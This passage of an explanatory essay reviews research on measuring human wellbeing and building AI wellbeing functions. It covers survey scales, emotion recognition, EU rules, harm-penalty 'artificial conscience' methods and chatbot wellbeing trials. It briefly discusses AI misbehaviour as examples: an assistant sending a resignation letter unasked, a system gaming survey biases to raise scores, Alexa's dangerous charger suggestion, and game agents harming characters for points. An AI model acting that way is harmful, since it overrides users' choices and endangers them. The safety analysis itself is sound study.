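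### Evidence that the numbers mean something

Bond and Lang prove that stretching a happiness scale can reverse rankings, but they don't prove that the stretching required resembles how people use the scale. Other researchers have tried to find out whether it does.

One way to test these ratings is to check whether they predict what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia. It compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital by the next. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to do each of these things. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and marital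 status. The margins were often small. For job changes in Germany, the rating model explained 10.3% of the variation, compared with 9.0% for the model using the other variables.

The relation was also close to a straight line, so a one-point drop went with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving anywhere on the scale. We would expect this if people treated the steps as equal, but it does not prove that they do, because the link between real dissatisfaction and quitting could be curved in a way that hides uneven steps. The main analysis compared people with themselves in other years, so it supports taking the accountant seriously when her job rating falls from 7 to 4, but it does not show that her 7 reflects the same satisfaction as a colleague's 7.

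In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran experiments on whether people treat the steps on a wellbeing scale as equal, and found that they depart from this only mildly. They then reanalysed 72 published papers to see how many results could be reversed if the steps were unequal. About 60% could be if the answers showed only order, but the figure fell to about 20% when the steps were no more unequal than the experiments made plausible.

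That is reassuring about the direction of effects but not about their size. Under the same plausible stretching of the scale, the estimated importance of unemployment relative to income could vary by a factor of ten. A designer can trust the surveys on whether losing a job makes people less happy, but a wellbeing function also has to calculate how much extra pay would make up for a less secure job, and that amount depends heavily on an assumption about the scale.

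### Differences between people

People may also use the same scale differently. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) looks for this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, participants rated how dark circles were on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who gives the circles higher numbers than other people do may also give higher numbers when rating their life.

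They describe each person's habits with two numbers. A shift makes all answers higher or lower, and a stretch makes someone use more or less of the scale:

answer = shift + stretch × wellbeing + error

Suppose two people both have a true wellbeing of 60. The first has a stretch of 1 and a shift of 10, so they answer 70 (60 × 1 + 10). The second has a stretch of 1.1 and a shift of −10, so they answer 56 (60 × 1.1 − 10). An assistant that ignored these differences in how people answer would give the second person more help, although both are equally well off.

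Among about 3,350 workers on an online platform, those who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions tended to report higher wellbeing. When Benjamin and colleagues removed random error and differences in scale use, the variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality in happiness may therefore be differences in how people answer.

Calibration works better for groups than for individuals. With a realistic number of questions, the corrected score for any one person is biased and noisy, so asking the accountant to rate a few circles would not reveal her true happiness. The method also assumes that everyone sees the circles the same way. In one test, the correction brought people's ratings of their own height on a 0–100 scale closer to their height in real units.

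### When the same score changes meaning

Comparing the accountant's ratings only with her own earlier ones removes the effect of any rating habit that stays constant. But her standards can change. Suppose she rates her life at 6 in January, moves to a better team, and rates it at 6 again in December. She may have got used to the new team and be no happier than before. Or she may be happier but now know how good a job can be, so that a 6 stands for a happier life than it did in January.

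One way to check whether people's standards have changed is to ask them to rate their past. If someone rates her life a 6 in December and says it was a 4 in January, it has improved by two points by her present standards. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, apply this idea to whole countries, allowing for errors of memory. Americans' reported life satisfaction stayed roughly flat for decades while incomes rose, but the figures corrected for changing standards show a substantial rise between the 1950s and the early 2000s. In Ukraine, average life satisfaction was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show a large loss after the Russian invasion. A system that used only the uncorrected scores could conclude that the war had done no harm.

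The correction relies on memory, which has its own biases. In their earlier paper *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik found that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse. If the accountant is in a good mood in December, she may remember January as worse than it was. Prati and Senik also accept that a change of standards and a real return to the old level of happiness produce the same flat scores, and they do not estimate how much each contributes.

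People's standards seem to shift most when something important happens. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found in British data that unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people use the scale. This is a problem for an assistant because it most needs to measure large changes in people's lives correctly. The OECD's longer survey includes a question about life satisfaction one year ago. An assistant could ask the same question and treat a conflict between the remembered score and the recorded one as a warning that the scale may have moved.

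### Mood, question order and the wish to please

Passing influences can also affect how people answer. In a 1983 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore phoned people on sunny and rainy days, and those called on sunny days reported higher life satisfaction. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no consistent effect of the weather. Everyday mood may therefore matter less for large surveys than the early experiment suggested. Good and bad moods also tend to cancel out across thousands of people, but mood can still skew a single answer from one person.

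The order of questions has a better-documented effect. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found that Americans rated their lives lower when an interviewer had just asked them about politics. The OECD therefore advises putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never right after questions about income, employment or being a victim of crime. A chatbot can easily break this rule. If it asks the accountant to rate her life after she has talked about her bullying manager for twenty minutes, she will probably give a lower rating than if it had asked first.

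People may also give the answer they think will please. They tend to report higher wellbeing to an interviewer than in a web survey, although the gap is sometimes small. This fits the idea that some people hide unhappiness from an interviewer, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because people also report higher wellbeing by phone than face to face. A friendly chatbot that has advised someone for weeks may create some of the same pressure, especially if it asks whether its advice worked. A system trained to raise the score could learn to exploit any of these biases.

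Developers can reduce the problem by using a plain form outside the conversation, with fixed wording and a fixed schedule. The schedule matters because an assistant that asks only when the accountant opens the app would collect data mostly on days when she wanted help.

### Why one user's answers are a weak signal

Even an unbiased answer contains a lot of noise. The OECD dropped questions about yesterday's feelings from its shortest survey partly because they need large samples, since any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. It advises against using these questions with fewer than 2,000 people, and an assistant with one user has only one person to ask.

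The calculation used to plan trials shows how serious this is. Suppose researchers give an assistant to one group of n people and not to another group of the same size. With scores measured in SD, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual standard, researchers count a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

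n = 15.7 ÷ d²

| True effect in SD | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.20 | 393 |
| 0.33 | 144 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points in the population, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point. An improvement of that size would be worth having in a product with a hundred million users, but none of them could notice it in their own scores.

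Even if the trial by Luettgau and colleagues had split its 2,302 participants equally into two groups, it would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect smaller than about 0.12 SD, according to this formula. The trial found no lasting benefit from the chatbot's advice, which is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.05 SD.

Unreliable questions increase the required sample size further. If a question has a reliability of 0.59, random error makes up 41% of the variation in answers, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.59. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD in people's true satisfaction would then take about 10,600 people per group. A questionnaire before the trial reduces the required sample, because researchers can adjust for each person's starting score. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, the trial needs about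 64% as many people.

The same formula applies to weeks in one person's life. Suppose the move to a quieter team raises the accountant's weekly score by 0.2 points, and her score varies from week to week with an SD of 1. To detect the gain reliably, the assistant would need 393 weekly scores from before the move and 393 from after, about fifteen years of data in total. Even that assumes that each week's score is independent of the last and that nothing else in her life changes.

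van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, point to a related mismatch: wellbeing changes slowly, while developers update AI systems quickly. A company could replace the accountant's assistant several times before her answers showed whether the first version had helped.

### Why the comparison has to be random

A company with millions of users has enough answers to overcome the noise, but the difference between its users and non-users still has two parts:

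observed difference = effect of the assistant + difference that would have existed anyway

The second part can be large, because people often look for help when they feel worst. If the accountant's score is usually 6 and she downloads the assistant in a week when it is 4, her score will probably return to about 6 within a month whatever the assistant does. Data from ten thousand users like her would give a very precise estimate of a two-point improvement, even if the assistant had no effect.

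Statisticians can compare users with non-users of the same age, income and health, but they can only match people on what they have measured. People who download the assistant may also be more determined to change their lives, or have friends who urged them to. When chance decides who gets the assistant, the two groups are alike on average in all these respects and in how they used the scale at the start. A lottery or another accident can have the same effect without a planned trial, provided chance really did decide. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that results from natural experiments of this kind were much less likely to be reversed by a different reading of the scale.

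Random assignment does not remove biases that the assistant itself creates. If its users come to expect more from their jobs, or want to please it, only their group's answers will shift. Giving the other group a similar chatbot with a different purpose can reduce the bias from wanting to please, and so can having someone outside the company ask the questions. Changes in expectations are harder to rule out, so a trial should also record measures that do not depend on a rating scale, such as sick days or whether people are still in the same job.

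For small, repeatable suggestions, an assistant can run a trial on a single user. Each working day, it could decide at random whether to remind the accountant to take a walk at lunch, then compare her evening mood on days with and without the reminder. If the reminder improved her mood by 0.33 SD, and its effect did not carry over to the next day, the assistant would need about 288 working days to detect it. The assistant cannot test a resignation this way, because she can try it only once. It needs results from other people whose choices were partly decided by chance, and studies like Levitt's coin toss are rare.

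## Estimating happiness without asking

A weekly questionnaire misses most of the accountant's week, and she would soon tire of an hourly one. Developers have therefore tried to estimate happiness from things people produce anyway, such as messages, speech, facial movements and heartbeats. An assistant also has to predict how an event would affect someone, which is a separate task. It could detect from the accountant's messages that she is miserable today and still be unable to predict whether resigning would help.

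The natural way to check an estimate of someone's current feelings is to compare it with what that person reports. Many developers instead train and test their models on labels from observers, which are a weaker standard. A high score then shows only that the model agrees with other people's impressions.

### Text, voice, face and body

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Messages, posts or diary entries | Names of emotions, or a score from unpleasant to pleasant |
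| Voice | A few seconds of speech, sometimes with a transcript | One of several emotions, or scores for pleasantness and arousal |
| Face | A photograph or video | Facial movements, and an emotion inferred from them |
| Wearable sensor | Heart rate, sweating, movement and sleep | An estimate of arousal, stress or mood |

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to submit their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed, if any. Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each of the 729 posts. The usual score for such guesses is F1, which is 1 if the guesser finds all the writer's emotions and adds no wrong ones. The language models averaged 0.40. People who shared the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and those who differed in at least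 two of these averaged 0.28.

The models therefore identified the emotions in posts better than strangers did, but not well. On average across emotions, they detected half of what the authors had marked, and only 38% of their predictions were right. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The posts also limit what a model can measure, because authors marked the emotions a post expressed, which may differ from how they felt. If the accountant posts a cheerful picture of the office party on a wretched day, correctly labelling the post cheerful does not show how she feels.

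Voice models usually produce the kinds of labels found in the data behind *MATER* (2025), a system for recognising emotion in speech. Listeners sorted short podcast clips into eight emotions, such as anger and happiness, and rated them on seven-point scales for arousal (calm to active), dominance (weak to strong) and valence (negative to positive). Valence is the closest of these to affect. In a 2025 competition on the same collection of clips, the organisers' baseline model scored 33% on a version of F1 that gives all eight emotions equal weight. *ABHINAYA* (2025) describes an entry that reached 44% once fully trained.

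Older results are hard to compare with these. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites a finding that others could not reproduce the results of about 81% of papers using one popular set of recordings, mainly because researchers had no standard way to split the recordings into training and test data.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on listeners' labels could predict how speakers rated their own feelings. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement. In one set of 273 monologues, whose speakers rated their feelings immediately afterwards, a model that agreed with listeners about arousal at 0.48 agreed with the speakers at only 0.03. For valence, most models reached about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings. Human listeners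 did little better, with 0.35 for valence and no agreement on arousal, so much of the difficulty comes from how little people's feelings show in their speech.

The models did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. Agreement on valence rose to 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues and fell to nearly zero for the least significant. This result needs replicating, because a language model judged how significant each monologue was, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgements for obvious errors. If it holds, an assistant might learn how the accountant feels from hearing her describe her bullying manager, but not from hearing her dictate a shopping list.

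Some companies have sold software that they say reads emotions from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether particular facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. It cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies in which people showed the expected expression in 19% of emotional episodes on average. That is more often than chance would produce, but software that relies on the expected expression would miss most episodes.

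In two studies, few winners of judo matches gave the smile with raised cheeks that many researchers regard as a sign of real happiness, although winning ought to make people happy. In one study, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all while interacting with other people. In the other, 25 of 119 did.

Working backwards from a face to a feeling is harder still, because people make the same face for different reasons. Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and adds that they also scowl when they are not. Suppose the accountant is angry for 5% of her working day and scowls for a quarter of that time. Suppose she also scowls for 5% of the rest of the day, while reading spreadsheets. The share of her scowling that comes from anger is then

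(0.05 × 0.25) ÷ (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 21%

Software that detected every scowl perfectly would still be wrong about her anger four times out of five.

Faces are more informative about groups than about individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 short videos. The average facial reaction to a video was a very good predictor of the average feeling people reported, but individuals varied a great deal. A film studio could use this method to find out which scenes amuse an audience, but it would not help an assistant with one user.

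Later work has not restored support for the idea that each emotion has a standard facial expression. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion, and their expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 article, describes the link between felt emotion and facial expression as weak and variable.

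A system that targets affect needs to estimate only valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, without naming the emotion. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) gives some support for this simpler goal, describing studies in which people from different cultures disagreed about which emotion a face showed but agreed on how pleasant and how aroused it looked. But agreement about how a face looks doesn't establish how the person feels, since an accountant may smile at her manager all afternoon because she has to.

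A wristband can record the accountant's pulse all day without interrupting her, but her pulse also rises when she climbs stairs or drinks coffee. Barrett and colleagues note that such bodily changes do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A wristband may still be able to detect physical tension, which is a more modest task than naming an emotion. An assistant could tell the accountant that her pulse has been high all week and leave her to work out why.

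### Privacy and the EU's ban

The accountant can skip a question or answer 7 when she means 5, but she has much less control over what her voice and pulse reveal. A microphone also picks up colleagues who never agreed to take part. If El-Tawil and colleagues are right about personal significance, the assistant would be most accurate with the recordings she would least want anyone else to hear. Processing them on her phone and then deleting them would reduce the risk, but the resulting record of her moods would still interest an employer or an insurer. An inaccurate record could also hurt her, for example by labelling her an angry employee because she frowns while working on spreadsheets.

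Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. It does not cover software that infers mood only from the wording of staff emails, although data protection law still applies.

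Under the guidelines' narrow reading of the exception, an employer cannot rely on it to monitor stress in general or to look for signs of burnout. So the accountant's firm could not install an assistant that judges her mood from her voice, even if the firm sincerely wanted happier staff.

She could choose such an app for her private life. Outside work and education, the Act allows most emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so providers must manage its risks and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use it must also tell people when they are exposed to it. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

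### Guessing life satisfaction from a profile

Sensors and messages mostly concern affect. To estimate life satisfaction, researchers have given a language model a description of someone's circumstances and asked it to guess how satisfied the person said they were. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, did this for 64,000 World Values Survey participants, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Each profile listed details such as age, income, health, employment, country and how much freedom the person felt they had. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) then predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

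The language models' estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the results, was off by 1.37. Regression had an advantage, because the researchers fitted its weights to the answers of 80% of the people and tested it on the rest, while the language models had no such training. The language models were also small, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Surveying some people and fitting a simple formula predicted the others' answers better than these models could without a survey, but this does not show that language models cannot learn the task.

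Both methods did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the language models did especially badly. A system meant to help people would most need to find this group. The language models exaggerated the effects of unemployment and poor health, and three of the four exaggerated the effect of education. All four gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom.

The models underestimated how much satisfaction differs between countries. After adjusting for individual circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it, while the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were less satisfied, but the models missed most of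 this. Their errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from.

Another cause of the errors may be that the models rely partly on similarities in wording. The researchers gave them fabricated papers reporting, for example, that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. GPT, Gemma and Llama then also changed their predictions for people with similar-sounding habits, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends, which none of the papers mentioned. This reliance on wording could explain why the models overrate education, which people often write about as a route to a good life.

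When the researchers added a sentence telling Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for the region improved but remained too high. Its predictions for Latin American countries also changed, although the sentence did not mention them.

A profile is also a poor way to track one person's happiness over time. If the accountant moves to a quieter team, her age, education, income and country stay the same, so the prediction would barely change even if her life had become much better.

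### Training a wellbeing function on ranked pairs

To compare the accountant's options, an assistant has to score events that have not happened yet. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, trained models to do this for short written scenarios. They asked online workers to write two similar scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person described. In one pair, someone's mother insists on either getting text messages during their first date or coming along, and the text messages rank as more pleasant. Other workers then ranked the same scenarios, and the researchers dropped those on which people substantially disagreed, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

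The model gives each scenario a score U. If workers ranked scenario a above scenario b, the model's loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a ranks higher. If the model scores the text messages at 2 and the mother's company at 0, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model so that the scenarios people preferred get higher scores. Afterwards, the model can score a new scenario without comparing it to another.

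Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, gives three examples of such scores:

| Scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| A train is heading for three people, and the narrator pulls a lever so that it hits one person instead | −4.6 |
| The narrator does not pull the lever | −7.9 |
| Someone touches a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger | −6 |

The coin example comes from a real incident. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested it to a ten-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge. A system that checked its suggestions against a wellbeing function could have rejected this one because of its low score.

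The scores predict which scenarios people would rank as more pleasant, not how much happiness each one contains. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and zero does not mark the point where life is neither good nor bad. The gap of 3.3 between the two train scenarios means that the model gives a 96% chance that people would rank pulling the lever as more pleasant, but it does not measure how much better that outcome is. If the scores were amounts of wellbeing, touching the coin would be worse than letting a train hit someone. The workers had also ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person described, who in the train example is the one standing at the lever. Their instructions did not require them to consider the people on the track.

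The model behind the train scores made absurd errors. It gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a score of 14.9, and it gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher score than a severe car accident. The best model in the 2020 study ranked 82% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 67% of a harder set, where guessing would give 50%. Today's much larger models would probably avoid most of these mistakes.

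In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) used the same loss on video. They collected 26,670 silent clips of about 14 seconds each and asked nine people to compare each pair, keeping only pairs on which at least eight agreed. Their best model chose the more pleasant clip 86.7% of the time. It put only 44.6% of lists of three or four clips in the right order, compared with 17% by chance. Most of its advantage over chance on pairs came from earlier training on recognising human actions, without which it chose correctly only 63.4% of the time.

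### Why these scores are not outcomes

In the text version, workers ranked scenarios as they thought a typical American would. In the video version, workers were asked which clip other workers would find more pleasant. Neither project measured how a scenario affected anyone's life. A model that scored 100% on either test would have learned to predict the workers' judgements, including any mistakes that most of them shared.

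For short videos, such guesses are probably good. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked viewers which of 27 emotions they felt while watching the clips. A simple formula using those reported feelings predicted the pleasantness rankings 89.6% of the time, so people's guesses about others were consistent with what viewers said they felt. But the clips last only a few seconds, and most people know from experience how it feels to see a kitten or a car crash.

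Workers have much less of that experience to draw on when judging a resignation. They would probably rank "I quit the job I dreaded" above "I went back to the job I dreaded" because they would imagine the relief of leaving. They would not know the accountant's bank balance six months later or whether her next manager was any better. A model trained on such guesses would learn the errors people usually make when predicting feelings. The researchers also dropped disputed pairs, which removed many of the cases where people differ, and those are often the cases where someone needs advice.

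The pairwise method can use measured outcomes instead of guesses. Developers could train the same kind of model on pairs of real people in similar circumstances, ranked by their life satisfaction a year after one resigned and the other stayed. They would need a great many pairs, and who resigned would have to be random. Mazeika and colleagues discourage deploying systems trained on their data, because most of their annotators were American and the labels do not represent how individuals or people in other cultures would respond. They also warn that models of this kind could make persuasive or addictive media more effective.

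### The artificial conscience

A rough wellbeing function might still be good enough to stop an AI agent from doing serious harm. The AI Safety Book describes an "artificial conscience", a second model that checks the actions of a system whose main goal has nothing to do with wellbeing. Agents that learn from rewards often estimate a value Q for each action, which is the total reward they expect if they take it. The conscience lowers that value when predicted wellbeing U falls below a threshold τ:

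Q′ = Q − γ if U < τ, and Q′ = Q otherwise

Here γ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the accountant's assistant earns rewards for getting her into a new job quickly, and its designers choose τ = −3 and γ = 10 (invented figures).

| Action | Q | U | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send her resignation letter tonight without asking | 9 | −5 | −1 |
| Wake her at midnight with new vacancies | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| Show her the vacancies in the morning | 6 | 2 | 6 |

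The conscience makes the assistant wake her at midnight instead of sending the letter. Because −2 is above the threshold, the assistant could do this every night for a month without a penalty. Waiting until morning would be kinder, but the conscience gives no credit for that. The penalty can also be too small. If sending the letter had a value of 19, it would still have the highest value after losing 10 points. Designers also have to set the threshold by hand, since the training method leaves the zero point of U arbitrary.

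Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested the idea in 25 text adventure games, where agents can steal from or kill other characters and sometimes earn points for it. Their main method penalised actions that a separate model classed as immoral, with a penalty of γ = 10. The average harm score per game session, which counts worse acts more heavily, fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. Progress through the games hardly changed, but even without the penalty, agents earned under 4% of the available points.

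The researchers also tried a version that used wellbeing scores. It reduced harm less overall, to 2.44, but prevented more of the worst acts, which fell to 0.040 per session, compared with 0.054 for the main version. When they replaced the learned model with the games' own labels of harmful acts, the harm score dropped to 0.13. This suggests that the penalty works well when the system recognises harm correctly, and that most of the remaining harm came from failures to recognise it.

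Some of those failures result from the design. The main version was given only a short description of the action, such as "I press the button", without the situation around it. An assistant's conscience with the same limit might approve "I send the email" when the email is a resignation letter. Including the situation would help here, but the model would still have to predict consequences that the text doesn't mention.

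Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared an artificial conscience with a newer method in ten text games. Their method leaves the trained agent as it is and mixes its choices with those of models that detect harmful actions:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × agent's choice + α × harm models' choice

The parameter α sets how much the harm models control the agent's choices, from not at all at 0 to entirely at 1. The table shows the points each system earned and how often it reduced other characters' wellbeing, scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

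| System | Game points | Harm to others' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained only for points | 29.7 | 177 |
| Agent trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Newer method, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 102 |
| Newer method, α = 1 | 11.9 | 96 |
| Random actions | 12.0 | 100 |

The artificial conscience removed most of the extra harm, and the agent lost about two points. With the newer method, harm to wellbeing fell slightly further, but the agent lost about half its points or more. The newer method's main advantage is that an operator can change α, or the kinds of harm it covers, without retraining the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues show that an operator can also use it to reverse an agent's earlier ethical training. None of the systems did much better than random actions at avoiding harm to other characters, and even a perfect result would have meant only that the agent didn't harm them.

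## Machines that help with mood, goals and meaning

An estimate of the accountant's happiness helps her only if a system acts on it. Most of the systems that researchers have tested make suggestions in conversation, and the user decides whether to follow them. In some trials, users' moods improved or they made more progress towards their goals, but in others the system did no better than a written questionnaire or a chat about hobbies.

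### How a helping system works

Flourish, the app with the chatbot Sunnie, works in a loop. With the accountant as its user, the loop would run like this:

1. She opens the app on a Tuesday evening and records how she feels.
2. Sunnie asks what happened, and they have a short conversation. After a good event, the chatbot encourages her to savour it or tell someone about it. After a bad one, it helps her name the feeling and look at the event in another way.
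3. The app suggests a short activity, such as writing in a journal, listing three good things about the day, walking outdoors or paying someone a compliment.
4. She does it, or she doesn't.
5. The app rewards her with a badge and a longer streak, and once a week it compiles a report on her moods. Her moods and past activities also affect what it suggests next.

The fourth step matters most, and the app has the least information about it. If the accountant thanks a colleague who covered for her, the app can record that she completed the activity, but it has no record of whether the colleague was pleased or whether the two had lunch together the next day.

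The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which predicts what kinds of help will last. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting from one's own choice), competence (feeling able to do things well) and relatedness (feeling close to other people). People tend to keep doing things that meet these needs. If they act only for a reward or to avoid guilt, they tend to stop when the reward or guilt goes away.

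According to this theory, the suggestion to thank a colleague is more likely to work than the badge for doing so. An assistant that helps the accountant practise a difficult conversation with her manager should also help her more than one that writes all her difficult emails, because practice builds competence. To support relatedness, a designer can have the chatbot keep the user company, as companion chatbots do, or have it encourage the user to connect with other people. Flourish's designers chose the second approach, but they also included badges and streaks, which, by this theory, should motivate people only while they keep receiving them.

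### Mood

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested the Flourish app on 486 undergraduates at three American colleges in autumn 2024, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a waiting list or to the app, with instructions to use it at least two days a week. They surveyed everyone at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

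At week six, positive affect (feelings such as calm and vigour) was 0.33 SD higher in the app group than on the waiting list. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the app group were above the waiting-list average, compared with 50% if the app had done nothing. Students with the app also became less lonely and felt more strongly that they belonged at their college. The app had no clear effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress. It may have made good feelings more common without making bad ones rarer, and a single happiness score would not show that difference.

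Some of the benefit came from preventing a decline. As the term went on, scores on a broad scale of flourishing fell slightly among students on the waiting list and stayed level in the app group. The app group's overall positive affect did not clearly rise above its starting level, so a student using Flourish might not have noticed any improvement.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of positive results suggests. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and the two groups diverged over time on six of them, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect. With twelve tests, a strict correction requires a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004, and none of the six is that low. The difference in positive affect at week six is below the threshold, with a p-value of 0.002, but the test compared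 the groups at only one point in time.

The waiting list is a larger problem, because students on it knew they were missing something, while those using the app knew researchers hoped it would help. Any regular activity that asks students to notice their moods might have had the same effect. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and another advises it and owns shares. Researchers without such ties recruited the students and collected the data, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

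It is also unclear how much the students used the app. They reported an average of 3.49 days a week, but the figures for each two-week period add up to about 16 days in six weeks, or 2.6 a week. Only 43% kept to the two-day minimum throughout.

Trials with people who have clinical symptoms have found effects where the Flourish trial found none. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy. More than 70 specialists had spent over 100,000 hours refining it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. *The Digital Mirror* reports that the trial had 210 participants. All of them had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among people who used Therabot for four weeks than among those on a waiting list. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*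 notes that the difference in weight concerns remained at eight weeks.

One likely reason for the contrast is that most of the students had few symptoms to relieve, unlike Therabot's users. The Therabot results are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can relieve distress, at least compared with waiting, but they provide little evidence about whether one can make someone like the accountant happier if she is unhappy at work but not ill.

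Simpler chatbots have also reduced symptoms of depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. Depressive symptoms consistently fell in the short term, but the results for anxiety were mixed. In the earliest randomised trial, depressive symptoms fell by about 0.44 SD more in students who used Woebot for two weeks than in students who received only information. Woebot followed scripts written before modern language models existed, so fluent conversation may not be necessary for this benefit.

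To find out whether a specialised chatbot is worth building, researchers have to compare it with a general one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. This was a pilot with about 60 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the effect of Flourish on positive affect.

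### Advice

The UK advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain from personal advice. Its comparison was much stricter than a waiting list because the control group also talked to GPT-4o, but about hobbies. The other eight groups discussed a personal problem, and the model had different instructions in each. All nine groups had about 256 people each.

That comparison measures a difference between two effects:

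measured difference = effect of discussing a problem − effect of discussing a hobby

Because everyone spent the same time with the same model, the trial can separate the value of personal advice from the pleasure of a friendly chat. It cannot show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it, because every group had a conversation. The difference between the two kinds of conversation would be zero if neither helped or if both helped equally. Average wellbeing in all the groups returned to roughly its starting level, which makes a lasting benefit from either kind less likely, but nobody knows how wellbeing would have changed without the conversations.

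The model also gave advice in the hobby chats, making suggestions in about four of every ten replies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed some. Someone who starts running again after a chat about running may benefit as much as someone who follows advice about stress.

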